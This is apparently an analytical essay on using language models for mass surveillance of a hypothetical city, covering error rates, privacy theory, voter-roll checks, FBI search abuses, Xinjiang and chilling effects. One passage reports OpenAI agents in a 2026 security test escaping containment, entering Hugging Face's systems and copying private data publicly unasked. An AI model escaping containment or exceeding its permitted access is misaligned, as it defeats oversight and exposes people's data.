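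This result is less certain than it sounds because the researchers tested only 5,000 people without a match. Among 1 million people, 100 would have a match, and the system would find nine of them. To keep 90 percent precision, it could give only one wrong name among the other 999,900. One false alarm among the 5,000 tested would correspond to 200 in a million, and precision would fall to about 4 percent. The result therefore depends on a setting at which the system raised no false alarms in the test. By the usual rule of thumb, no false alarms in 5,000 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 600 in a million, and a rate that high would put precision below 2 percent.

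The calculation is good evidence that a strict setting can keep false alarms rare, but the figure for one in 10,000 is an extrapolation. The researchers also left out their strongest system, because testing it reliably at such low rates would have cost too much.

Thees and colleagues tested their system on 43 volunteers and judged, by searching manually, that 16 of them could not be named, even partly, from public sources. The system correctly gave no name for 14 of those 16, but it named the wrong person in one case and picked the wrong household in another. Sixteen people are too few to establish an error rate, but one wrong name in 16 is far higher than one in a million.

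### Errors that fall on particular groups

An average error rate can hide a group for which the system hardly works. In the ChatGPT history study by Zaman and Garimella, the model recognised 89 percent of the men but only half of the women, and it labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. They made up less than 6 percent of the donors, so these errors barely affected the overall score for age.

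The researchers read 600 of the model's explanations and found that it repeatedly took technical subjects as a sign of a man, technical skill as a sign of a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of a young person. The model recognised only 53 percent of the Pakistani donors, and it often placed Pakistanis and Nigerians in the United States or Britain. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but these explanations fit its mistakes.

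In the hypothetical city, people who live or work beside the main square would seem to attend every demonstration. Suppose there are 100,000 of them and the system wrongly flags 5 percent, compared with 0.56 percent of everyone else. The overall false-alarm rate would still be about 1 percent, but these people, a tenth of the population, would account for half of the false alarms. If they are mostly from one ethnic group or mostly poor, the list will be too. The city should measure the false-alarm rate separately for each neighbourhood and each legally protected group.

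### Confidence scores and human reviewers

A common response to these error rates is to keep only the names the model scores with high confidence. This works only if high-confidence answers are right more often than low-confidence ones. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 percent. An official who reads a score of 90 as a nine-in-ten chance that the answer is right may be badly wrong.

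A score that is wrong as a probability can still be useful for ranking answers. Lermen and colleagues got much better results by having a model compare proposed matches with one another and sort them from most to least plausible. On Reddit users' film discussions, however, this method identified less than half as many people as the model's own confidence scores did at the same precision, probably in part because a weaker model did the sorting. A scoring method that works on one holding may therefore fail on another.

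People often defer to a machine's output, which researchers call automation bias, so having a person check every name, another common answer, may not catch the errors. Just Security argues that the incentives in security work make this worse. An analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a flag that turns out to be right than for acting on one that turns out to be wrong.

Checking 10,445 names at 15 minutes each would take one person more than a year. If the city gave two people a month to do it, they would have less than two minutes for each name, which is probably enough time to read the model's reasons but not to look for evidence against them.

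Careful review would help a great deal but would not solve the problem. If the reviewers kept all 450 organisers and removed 90 percent of the wrong names, about 1,000 wrong names would remain and 31 percent of the list would be right. The city could test its reviewers by adding records of volunteers it knows are not organisers and counting how many the reviewers remove. If they remove few, the review is doing little to correct the list.

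### Citizenship checks on voter rolls

The United States has recently run a population-wide check of this kind. DHS operates Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), which was created to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits, and now urges states to use it to look for noncitizens on their voter rolls. SAVE matches people to government records and does not depend on a language model.

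Some state officials have reported faulty data in SAVE, according to ABC News' *System that DHS is urging states to use to assess voter rolls* (2026). An examination described in News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) found that 22 percent of the people SAVE flagged were US citizens. Precision was therefore at most 78 percent, and lower if some of the others were citizens who had not yet proved it. The figure does not measure how many noncitizens SAVE missed.

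Texas alone submitted the names of its 18 million registered voters for screening. When the Secretary of State's office announced the results in September 2026, it acknowledged serious errors, according to Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). Raw Story is a left-leaning outlet and its headline is not neutral, so an adviser should get the numbers from the state's announcement.

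SAVE's 22 percent is compatible with a very low false-alarm rate among all the voters it checks. Suppose a state checked 18 million voters and the system flagged 3,000, of whom 22 percent, or 660, were citizens. It would have wrongly flagged only about one voter in 27,000. The number flagged is invented, but the example shows that when the thing sought is rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can produce a list with many wrong names.

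Singh (2026), in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program*, warns that misuse of SAVE could stop eligible Americans from voting. Singh's publisher, the Brennan Center, campaigns for voting rights, but the 22 percent figure gives the warning some support. A wrongly flagged citizen is more likely to lose the vote if the state removes people from the rolls without notice than if it first sends a letter asking for proof of citizenship, which gives them a chance to correct the mistake.

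### Predictions that nobody can check

Errors about citizenship are comparatively easy to check because citizenship is a matter of record. A citizen whom SAVE wrongly flags can produce a passport or a birth certificate, and an auditor can count these errors, which is where the 22 percent figure comes from.

The city's question has no such answer. Suppose the model flags a woman in March as likely to organise a protest, and by December she has not. An official could say that the model was wrong, that she is still planning it, or that a police visit changed her mind. If the city acts on the list, it also changes what the people on it do, so their later behaviour is poor evidence of what they would have done otherwise.

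Surveillance can also make the list's errors look correct. Police who watch the people on the list will see them attend meetings and talk to activists. Many other residents do the same, but because nobody is watching them, the list will seem to have identified the right people.

A city could make the prediction easier to check by stating it precisely and setting a deadline, for example that a person will apply for a protest permit by 30 June. It would also have to leave the people on the list alone until then, which an agency that believed in the list would be reluctant to do. Without such a test, a person has little chance of getting off the list. Just Security describes a place on a watchlist as nearly impossible to challenge, and no document can prove that someone will not organise a protest.

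## Judging the harm to the people analysed

A resident whom the city wrongly lists as a protest organiser has an obvious complaint, but the other residents' complaint is harder to state. Suppose the city bought its location file lawfully, the model analysed all 1 million movement histories and flagged about 10,000 people, and no official opened the histories of the rest. Those roughly 990,000 people would never hear from the city. Whether the programme wrongs them depends partly on what privacy is, which philosophers dispute, and partly on what can happen to the results.

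### Control, access and context

On the control account, people have privacy as long as they decide who gets information about them. On the access account, they lose privacy only when someone actually takes the information in. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends the access account with the example of a diary left in a coffee shop. The owner returns half an hour later and finds it with a stranger who has not opened it. She lost control of the diary, but Macnish argues that she lost no privacy. By the same reasoning, an agency that stores emails nobody reads has not reduced the writers' privacy.

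Macnish still faults the agency, because someone who has lost control of her information is vulnerable. She cannot tell whether anyone has read it, so it is prudent for her to act as if someone has. He thinks this harm to her security can be worse than a loss of privacy.

The definition of privacy may therefore matter less than the debate suggests. In *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, Königs (2022) proposes using both terms, "control privacy" and "access privacy", and moving on to what surveillance does to people. The philosopher Haleh Asgarinia argues that a refined control account leads to the same verdicts as the access account.

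Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which the person gave it. To apply the theory, an assessor looks at who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about an illness to get health advice, and the chatbot later uses that information when drafting an email to the person's colleague. The person gave the information willingly, but for a different setting.

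The accounts give different verdicts on the city's programme.

| Account | City buys the file | Model reads every history | Officer reads the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Loss for everyone | Loss for everyone | Loss for everyone |
| Access | No loss | No loss, unless a model counts as a reader | Loss for the people listed |
| Contextual integrity | Breach, because people gave their location to get a forecast | Breach, because the model turns it into a judgement about politics | Breach |

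Contextual integrity fits the case best, because it explains why the same location record is harmless in a weather app and troubling in a police file. Its weakness is that norms can be unclear or change. If agencies buy location data for long enough, people may come to expect it, and officials could then claim that the purchases follow the norm.

### Whether a machine can invade privacy

Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, gave the best-known defence of machine reading after the press revealed that the NSA was monitoring Americans without court orders. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, Posner (2005) argued that there is so much data that computers have to sift it first. He held that this sifting cannot invade privacy, because a computer is "not a sentient being", and that it keeps most of the data from any human reader. Officers then see only what contains clues to a threat.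 He wrote that the only valid objection to officers seeing this data was that officials might use it to blackmail or intimidate political enemies, which he thought unlikely because the American government leaks so much. In a 2006 restatement that Young (2006) quotes, he imagined computers scanning all electronic communications in this way.

The New York Review of Books objected that Posner treated the harm to liberty as minimal as long as people know the computer is looking only for terrorists. His defence therefore depends on the purpose of the search as well as on no person reading the data. It does not cover residents of the city, who would know that the computer was looking for protesters.

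Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, offer a later version of this argument. They argue that people value privacy because they care how others see them and want some say in the impression they make. Being watched by a neighbour's cat does not threaten this, because a cat attaches no meaning to what it sees. They think AI is more like the cat than like its owner. They also argue that the data is very likely to be anonymous and that often nobody will look at it. The point about anonymity is much weaker now that an AI agent can sometimes identify the person in a record for a few dollars.

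Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, replied to Posner with a dilemma. If the machine understands what it analyses, it has breached privacy as a person would. If it does not, a person must finish the analysis and breaches privacy then. Müller took the second branch, since almost everyone agreed at the time that computers understood nothing. But the person who finishes the analysis looks only at the flagged records, so on this branch the other 990,000 residents have no grounds for complaint. The first branch would cover them, and language models have reopened the question of whether machines understand what they analyse.

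Chopra and White argue in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* that software should be judged by what it is able and empowered to do with information, so an assessor does not have to settle whether a model understands anything. A spam filter that can only move a message to another folder is a small threat, while a model that can write a profile, rank it against others and send it to the police is a much larger one, even if both "read" the same email. Chopra and White also expect the law to treat a company as knowing what its software learns, which would make it harder for the company to plead ignorance of its model's conclusions.

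Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, shows how a programme could violate the right to privacy even if nobody reads the data. If a man hides a camera in someone's house and never watches the footage, the victim has kept his privacy in the access sense, yet most people would say that his right to it was violated. Munch treats the right as protection against certain attempts to find things out. Gathering evidence is part of such an attempt even if the investigator never finishes, but merely buying an X-ray machine that could see through a neighbour's wall is not. Since the city would buy the phone records to answer a question about their owners, its purchase looks more like hiding the camera than buying the machine. Munch offers such an attempt only as a necessary condition for violating the right, so the argument does not settle whether the city's inquiry would be wrong.

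### What the results can do

Even if machine reading is harmless in itself, organisations act on the results, as Elliott and Soifer accept. An algorithm can use someone's data to lower her credit rating, and a lender can refuse her a mortgage, without any person forming an opinion of her. They call this a harm to security rather than privacy, but the label makes little difference to the person refused the mortgage.

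KC and colleagues describe a harm that arises although nobody discloses the sensitive fact. In their invented example, a cancer survivor lives in a country where the law lets her keep a past diagnosis from insurers. She tells a chatbot that she fears the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance form. Its draft leaves out the cancer but mentions her hospital check-ups and the time she took off work for her health. The insurer's software then rates her as a higher risk. KC and colleagues call such a harm compositional, meaning that each step is lawful, the harm depends on every step, and the outcome breaks the norms of the original setting. A lawyer might dispute that every step in the example is lawful, but it still describes the city's plan well. The broker's sale, the purchase and the reading of public posts could each pass a separate review, so the privacy officer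 needs to review the whole chain.

Stored results also create a risk that the raw records did not. A thief could use the city's list at once, but would have to analyse a month of coordinates first. Software can also leak data. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's agents got past their containment measures and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KC and colleagues, they retrieved a small amount of private information, and some copied private data from the test to a public place, though nobody had asked them to. Keeping a promise that "no human will see it" therefore depends on the whole system, including what the model can connect to.

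A model's summary can also be more revealing than the file it came from. Few officers would read ten years of someone's messages, but any officer would read a one-paragraph summary of her debts, her faith and her quarrel with her brother. Khan and colleagues found on Reddit that a few comments can reveal most of what can be learned about a person, and a summary picks out those comments. A summary may also surprise the person it describes. One person who saw what a model had inferred from his ChatGPT history said it had brought out things he might never have noticed in the logs.

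### Working out private facts from public ones

The city would also read public social media posts. In *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2019), the philosophers Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson argue that people can keep a right to privacy over facts they revealed without meaning to, so inferring such a fact from public information may violate that right. Many people think, by contrast, that nobody can have a privacy claim over what they have published or over anything that follows from it.

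Chen and colleagues, who built the system that profiles a person for under $3, give an example of how an AI agent can use public information to uncover what someone has tried to hide. A researcher posts a screenshot, with her name hidden, showing that a conference has accepted her first paper. Another of her posts praises the food near her campus, and the site shows which city she is posting from. If the city has only one university, and the conference publishes its authors and their employers, the agent can work out who she is.

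On Munch's view, a right against inference need not forbid the inferences people draw all the time and cannot help. A neighbour who notices a woman refusing wine may guess that she is pregnant, but the neighbour was not trying to find out, whereas someone who sets an agent to work on the woman's accounts is. Nor need such a right prevent journalists from using public records to expose corruption. A right to privacy can give way to a stronger public interest, and an official's use of public money is a different matter from a resident's health.

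It is also sometimes hard for a stranger to know what someone meant to reveal, though often it is easy. A woman who posts an invitation to a rally intends people to know that she is organising it, so by reading it the city learns nothing she wanted to keep private. If she has said nothing, and the model infers her role from late visits to a union office, the city has found out something she kept to herself. Cases between these two are harder, and a rule based on intention would leave officials a good deal of room to decide them in their own favour.

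Munch's example suggests that people can have a privacy complaint even when a model guesses wrongly about them and so discovers no private fact. In it, a bad reasoner reads someone's diary and comes away with only false beliefs, but she still had no business reading it. The same would apply to thousands of people on the city's list.

### Evidence for particular harms

**Watchlists.** Müller cites a 2006 press report that a US terrorism list held 325,000 names. Officials replied that, allowing for different spellings, it covered more than 200,000 people. About 32,000 entries were labelled "armed and dangerous" but also had the lowest handling code, so nobody would tell the FBI if police met one of them. Müller concludes that the suspicions were weak. The figures are old and concern a list that no language model compiled, but they show that an agency may keep people on a list even when it does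 not think police encounters with them are worth reporting. Good credentials do not always protect people from suspicion. openDemocracy's *Precarious privacy* describes Faisal Gill, a Navy veteran and lawyer who had held a high-level clearance at DHS and whose name appeared in the surveillance files that Snowden leaked.

The evidence of use is strongest for immigration decisions, because ICE has tools that give agents addresses drawn from merged files. There is less evidence of the results. Of the people SAVE flagged, 22 percent turned out to be citizens, but that figure measures errors in checking voter rolls, not wrongful arrests. Accurate data would not remove the harm, because a patient may still stop seeking treatment if agents use the address she gave Medicaid to find her.

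**Stalking and exposure.** Mireshghallah and Li report that ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions, so this detail could let a thief into an account. The example shows that such exposure is possible, but not how often it happens. Chen and colleagues looked for experiences of harm in 2,159 comments on a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled students' details. Commenters described feeling violated and helpless, and reported doxing, the publication of someone's private details to harass them. The study is evidence that these harms occur, but it can't establish how common they are, because the commenters were not a random sample and a model helped to sort the comments. Large leaks are well documented. Mireshghallah and Li note that public links exposed more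 than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

**Discrimination.** In tests, models have made more mistakes about some groups than others. Llama 3.3, for example, labelled nearly half the women in the ChatGPT study as men. Proof that a particular lender or employer refused someone because of such an inference is harder to find, partly because people rarely learn why they were refused. Accurate inferences can also lead to discrimination. The insurer in KC and colleagues' example correctly inferred health information that the law had allowed the woman to withhold from it.

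**Blackmail.** The Church Committee found that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King a tape made with microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, along with a note that he read as a demand to kill himself. The public learned of it about a decade later, and the NSA programme that Posner was defending had stayed secret for about four years. These delays weaken his argument that blackmail is a more remote danger than ever because American secrets soon leak. There is no comparable public case involving a language model, but a model can now search a large holding for the compromising passage, whereas a blackmailer used to need someone to listen to the tapes.

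### Which inferences users accept

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to rate what a model had inferred from their histories. Each person chose six inferences, and the researchers' tool selected as many as six more that it scored as most sensitive, for a total of 215. Participants felt more curious than upset, and their average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

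Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. The 23 inferences of this kind had an average comfort rating of 1.74, against 4.82 for those that were neither. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to know. One participant was uneasy about an inference concerning legal records and gender identity, given the political climate. Others objected when the model treated a pasted job description, or a question asked once, as a lasting fact about them.

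Who would use the inference made a large difference.

| Who would use the inference, and why | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to target adverts | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 |

This supports contextual integrity, since the inference was the same in each case and only the recipient and the use changed. The study cannot separate the effects of the two, because each recipient came with its own purpose. Participants were also young and familiar with AI, and saw the inferences in private. Most importantly for the city, the researchers did not ask about police or government agencies. An official could not properly cite the average of 4.0 as evidence that the public accepts mass analysis.

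### When a model could reduce intrusion

Critics should accept Posner's point that if an organisation is going to search people's records anyway, it may be better for software to do most of the reading. East Germany's secret police employed people to steam open letters and read them. Suppose police have a warrant for a suspect's mailbox of 20,000 messages and want the invoices from one supplier. Officers who searched by hand would read about his marriage and his friends' illnesses. A model could pick out 60 invoices without the officers reading the other messages.

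A model could also reduce the number of people officers investigate. If officers had phone-mast records from near three linked robberies, software could compare them and show officers only the phones present at all three, so bystanders at one scene would stay unseen. Ordinary software can already do this with phone records, and language models could do something similar with prose.

This benefit depends on several conditions. The model has to replace a search that people would otherwise carry out. The city's plan fails this condition, because nobody was going to read 1 million movement histories by hand. The question also has to be narrow and fixed in advance, or an officer could go on to search for things other than invoices. The system should delete whatever it inferred about people it did not flag, and should be unable to send data elsewhere. Tests should show that it rarely flags the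 wrong person. Officers should also need separate legal grounds before opening a flagged record. Müller argues that a machine's flag is too weak to supply those grounds, and a list that is only 4 percent correct supports his argument.

Königs considers the extreme case of a state in which nobody can ever misuse the data and the government uses it only to enforce just laws, now and in the future. He thinks objecting to surveillance there would be irrational, though he admits the idea still makes him uneasy and accepts that no real system is like this. The guarantee about the future is the hardest to meet. The council that approves the city's programme might keep every promise, but it cannot bind later councils, which would inherit the records and the model.

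## Judging the harm to political freedom

A later council that inherited the city's list of likely protest organisers could send police to their homes. It could let residents learn that the list exists, to discourage others from joining protests. It could also search the same records for something damaging about a judge, a reporter or a rival candidate. The evidence for these three harms is uneven. Governments have often used personal records to find their opponents. Research suggests that people who think they are watched give up some lawful reading and speech, but the measured effects are narrow. Officials have searched the records of politicians and journalists, but few of these cases involved analysing a whole population.

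### Inferring politics from everyday conversation

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether a model can tell which US party people favour from what they write about other subjects. On Debate.org, a site where users argued set questions, they found 3,511 people who had stated a party, almost evenly split between Republicans and Democrats. On Reddit they chose about 1,000 people whose comments had been well received in a conservative forum and about 1,000 from a Democratic one, then collected up to 100 recent comments that each person had made in other forums.

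GPT-4o read each text, guessed a party and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then combined these guesses into one prediction per person. Counting only the texts on which the model was most confident usually gave the best results. The table gives F1 scores, where random guessing would get 0.50.

| What the model judged | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text, on any subject | 0.65 | 0.62 |
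| One person, from non-political texts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| One person, from political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

In a test split evenly between two possible answers, an F1 of 0.80 means the model classified roughly four in five people correctly. On Debate.org, arguments about religion were nearly as revealing as arguments about politics, while those about sport, music and fashion were much less revealing. The model was also more confident about texts containing words such as "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift", which have picked up partisan associations.

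Some of the "non-political" material covered political issues, since users had filed debates about abortion under health and debates about the minimum wage under economics. The model still did well after the researchers used software to remove texts that might be openly political. A more serious limit is that everyone in the test was a partisan. Many people in a real population have no firm allegiance, and a model that must choose between two parties would assign them one anyway.

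The model's F1 was about 0.5 on its lowest-confidence texts and above 0.8 on its highest-confidence ones, so an agency could act only on the high-confidence cases.

A model can list opposition voters more reliably than protest organisers, because organisers are so rare that false matches spoil the list. Suppose half of the city's million residents oppose the council, and a model with enough of their posts is right about 80 percent of the people on each side. It would list 400,000 opponents correctly and 100,000 supporters by mistake. An official who wanted to steer tax audits towards opponents could accept that error rate. The inference adds little in the many US states where party registration is already a public record, and most where people keep their vote to themselves.

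### Political searches by the Army and the FBI

According to Just Security, US Army agents monitored and infiltrated civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrations and women's liberation groups during the Vietnam War. The Army never combined its files, which limited the damage. A model that can combine and summarise scattered records would remove much of that limit, though it would repeat any falsehoods the agents had recorded.

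The FBI's misuse of Section 702 data is more recent and better documented. Agents may search that data for an American only if they can reasonably expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. In an April 2022 opinion, made public in May 2023, the court that supervises the programme recorded many searches that failed this test. McBrien (2023) reports that the FBI improperly used the database 278,000 times. That total includes searches for crime victims, so it is not a count of political abuses.

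In June 2020 the FBI ran searches on more than 100 people arrested during racial justice protests in the preceding weeks. It maintained that the searches were likely to return foreign intelligence, but PBS reports that most of its reasons remain secret. An analyst also ran 13 searches on people suspected of involvement in the Capitol riot of January 2021, so the misuse affected people on both sides of politics.

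In a single search, an analyst covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department later decided that only eight of the identifiers, about one in 2,400, had strong enough ties to foreign influence to justify a search, according to a passage of the opinion quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The analyst may have sincerely suspected foreign interference in the campaign, but the search covered everyone who had given it money.

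This record is strong evidence that written rules did not stop the FBI from searching for people because of their political activity, but weak evidence of what happened to those people. For one group of improper searches, the court noted that the FBI had seen no raw communications as a result, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2023). FBI officials say the bureau has since changed its practice. The court and the Justice Department could count these errors because analysts had typed in names and other identifiers, which an analyst does not need to do when asking a language model an open question.

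### Critics of immigration enforcement

Some of the clearest allegations that a US agency is using AI to look for opinions concern foreigners living in the country lawfully. Three unions are suing the State Department and DHS with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that analysts at both departments use automated tools to look through visa holders' posts. DHS forwards some of its findings to the State Department, where officials consider whether to revoke a visa or to declare that the person's presence could harm foreign policy. Either decision allows DHS to arrest the person and begin deportation.

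Parts of this account draw on government sources, including a February 2025 State Department cable called "Catch and Revoke" and officials' testimony in another case. The claim that AI helped to review tens of thousands of students' accounts comes from a press report. In October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (Femia, 2026). At that stage a judge generally asks whether the alleged conduct would be illegal if it happened, so the ruling does not establish that the allegations are true.

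Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, wrote publicly in July 2025 that officials were working continuously to revoke or deny the visas of foreigners "who espouse hatred for America or its people". Officials have described a visa as a privilege that the country may withdraw from people who support terrorism. The dispute is largely over what counts as support. The unions say the government now counts criticism of Israel and of the Trump administration.

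National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 also applies to citizens. President Trump issued it in September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum, *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), directs the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which bring together the FBI and other police agencies, to investigate people who recruit others for political violence and the organisations that fund them.

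The memorandum lists the attacks that prompted it, including Kirk's murder, two attempts on Trump's life, the killing of a healthcare executive and a shooting at an ICE facility in Dallas. Police need to find people who are planning more such attacks. The memorandum gives agencies no new powers and requires them to follow existing law.

The concern is where it tells agencies to look. Trump named "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common threads behind the violence, along with extremism on migration, race and gender. He also told the Attorney General to identify motivations and other signs that violent groups share, to direct investigations. Anyone could turn such a list into a question for a language model. But many people are hostile to capitalism and very few of them commit violence, so almost everyone found by searching for that belief would have done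 nothing violent.

In December 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent guidance to federal prosecutors and police on how to apply the memorandum, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*. Wikipedia's *NSPM-7* reports that the guidance told agencies to search their existing files for material on antifa, a loose network of anti-fascist activists with no central leadership. An adviser should confirm this in the guidance itself, because it would mean that agencies were putting records gathered for other reasons to a new political use.

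The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. investigated left-leaning groups during Minnesota immigration crackdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes an investigation that arose from the memorandum. In early 2026, after thousands of immigration agents arrived in Minnesota, DHS began investigating unions, a climate group and socialist organisations that it suspected of helping violent protesters. It obtained more than three years of financial records from the climate group, the Sunrise Movement, and from the Communications Workers of America, one of the unions in the visa lawsuit. Undercover agents attended meetings in libraries, parks and churches, and joined activists' group chats on the encrypted app Signal.

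Prosecutors later charged 15 people. The indictment describes some conduct that was clearly violent or obstructive, such as throwing blocks of ice at police vehicles. None of the organisations had been charged by August 2026, although prosecutors had shown grand jurors a slide naming 18 groups as part of a conspiracy, including the country's largest federation of unions and a small Minneapolis bike shop. The documents became public through a motion by a defence lawyer, who had an interest in what they showed. The government has declined to explain its tactics. The US attorney in Minnesota has said that his office distinguishes lawful protest from crime.

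The report describes no use of AI, but it includes an episode in which AI could have been used. Agents noted the licence plates of people who had attended a protest meeting at a church in Roseville. They used the plates to get names, searched social media for pictures and compiled profiles of detailed personal information. A team of agents could do this for one meeting, but an AI agent could now do much of the work for a few dollars a person, so a government could afford it for every meeting.

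The memorandum has also had influence outside federal agencies. The Intercept (2026) obtained documents in which local fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence, had borrowed some of the memorandum's language about the left.

### Xinjiang

The most complete example of a government using merged records against a population is in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most of the country's Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which draws on checkpoints, cameras, phone inspections and home visits by officers to flag people for investigation.

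Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the platform for its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The app prompted officers to investigate people who used unusually large amounts of electricity, avoided their neighbours or had software for getting round internet censorship. Almost none of this is criminal in itself. People had written the simple rules behind these prompts, and applying them did not require a language model.

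Later that year the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked Chinese government papers known as the China Cables. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training", the government's term for its detention camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The government has described the centres as vocational training to prevent extremism.

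The bulletin is disturbing partly because accuracy hardly mattered. A government that wrongly flags someone normally faces consequences, because a court throws out the case or a newspaper reports the mistake. In Xinjiang, suspicion was enough for detention, and neither courts nor newspapers were free to object. The platform's use there shows how quickly officials can act on a list when nothing restrains them, but it does not prove that similar software would lead to camps in a country with working courts.

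There is less evidence about language models. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for monitoring systems. One proposed system would have compared Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records to warn of their movements. The requests are evidence that someone wanted to build such systems, but not that anyone did. A Chinese agency with its own models would have no need to ask an American company for help.

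### People who stay quiet

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they think someone is watching. The effect depends on what people believe, so a monitoring system that works badly or does not exist can still deter them, and a secret system deters nobody until people learn of it.

Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 gave researchers a natural experiment, because millions of people learned at about the same time that the NSA was collecting internet data. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, over 32 months. Views had been rising before the leaks, then dropped by about 20 to 30 percent, depending on the calculation, and kept declining.

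In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches over the same period. They had people rate 282 search terms for how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the government. In the United States, searches for the terms rated riskiest fell by about 5 percent.

A fall in views or searches has many possible causes, including fading news coverage of a subject. Two studies of different services with similar results are more convincing than either alone, but they rely on the same event. They count page views and searches, not people, so it is unclear whether a few readers stopped completely or many read slightly less. Some may have found the same information elsewhere. Penney's data ends about 14 months after the leaks, which is long enough to rule out a brief scare but not to show whether readers had returned five years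 later. A fall in reading about terrorism also does not show that fewer people joined political parties or marches.

Elizabeth Stoycheff studied political speech more directly in an experiment published in 2016. She reminded some of 255 people, chosen at random, that the NSA monitors online activity. She then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State and asked how willing they would be to comment on it or share it. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they thought others disagreed with them. This effect appeared mainly, and perhaps surprisingly, among people who believed the surveillance was justified. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the traffic studies, but the experiment measured only what people said they would do about one post, minutes after the reminder.

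The unions' lawsuit provides recent evidence directly about AI monitoring. EFF reports on a survey of members on whether they had changed their social media activity because of the government's monitoring of opinions online.

| Respondents who knew of the programme | United Auto Workers | Communications Workers of America |
|---|---|---|
| All members | Over 60% | Over 30% |
| Members who were not US citizens | Over 80% | Over 40% |

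Members most often said they had changed what they posted about the Trump administration. Some also went to fewer rallies, and one chose not to report unpaid wages. These effects are far larger than those in the studies from the Snowden years, probably because the people surveyed had watched the government arrest others over their views.

The survey is weaker evidence than its percentages suggest. The unions are suing over the programme, the answers are self-reported, and members who felt strongly were probably more likely to respond. The percentages cover only members who had heard of the programme. The survey also cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of the threats and arrests. It does support the narrower conclusion that fear spreads beyond the people at risk, because some of those who changed their behaviour were citizens, whom the government cannot deport.

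The privacy officer in the hypothetical city could collect better evidence than this. Before the programme starts, the city could record the number of protest permits, speakers at council meetings and comments on public consultations, and then compare the trend with that in similar cities without such a programme. A drop would not prove that the programme caused it, but without the earlier figures nobody could check a claim by the council that nothing had changed.

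Oversight requires the city to publish what the programme does, but publishing it will frighten some people. A notice that also states what the city may not ask, and who checks that it complies, should do less damage than a rumour.

### Courts, the press and political rivals

Officials with access to a bulk holding can look up the people who are supposed to hold them to account. The improper FBI searches included searches for members of Congress, a congressional chief of staff, political commentators and journalists, according to the Brennan Center. The Center does not explain in its summary why the FBI searched for them or what it did with the results. A spy agency can have a proper reason to search for a congressman, for instance if a foreign service is trying to recruit him, but he cannot tell such a search from an attempt to find something to use against him.

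Two court rulings from 2026 help to explain why bulk holdings of personal data matter for political freedom. In January the Justice Department sent grand jury subpoenas to Minnesota's governor, its attorney general and the mayor of Minneapolis, demanding internal communications about immigration enforcement. Minnesota's attorney general challenged the subpoenas, and in June Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz blocked the effort, calling an investigation meant only to harass opponents "blatantly unlawful and unethical", according to NBC Palm Springs' *Judge Dismisses DOJ Probe Into Governor Walz* (2026). The department could not give him a single example of suspicious conduct. In a separate case, Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports that a federal judge in Washington struck down the department's policy of collecting states' unredacted voter data to compare with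 immigration records.

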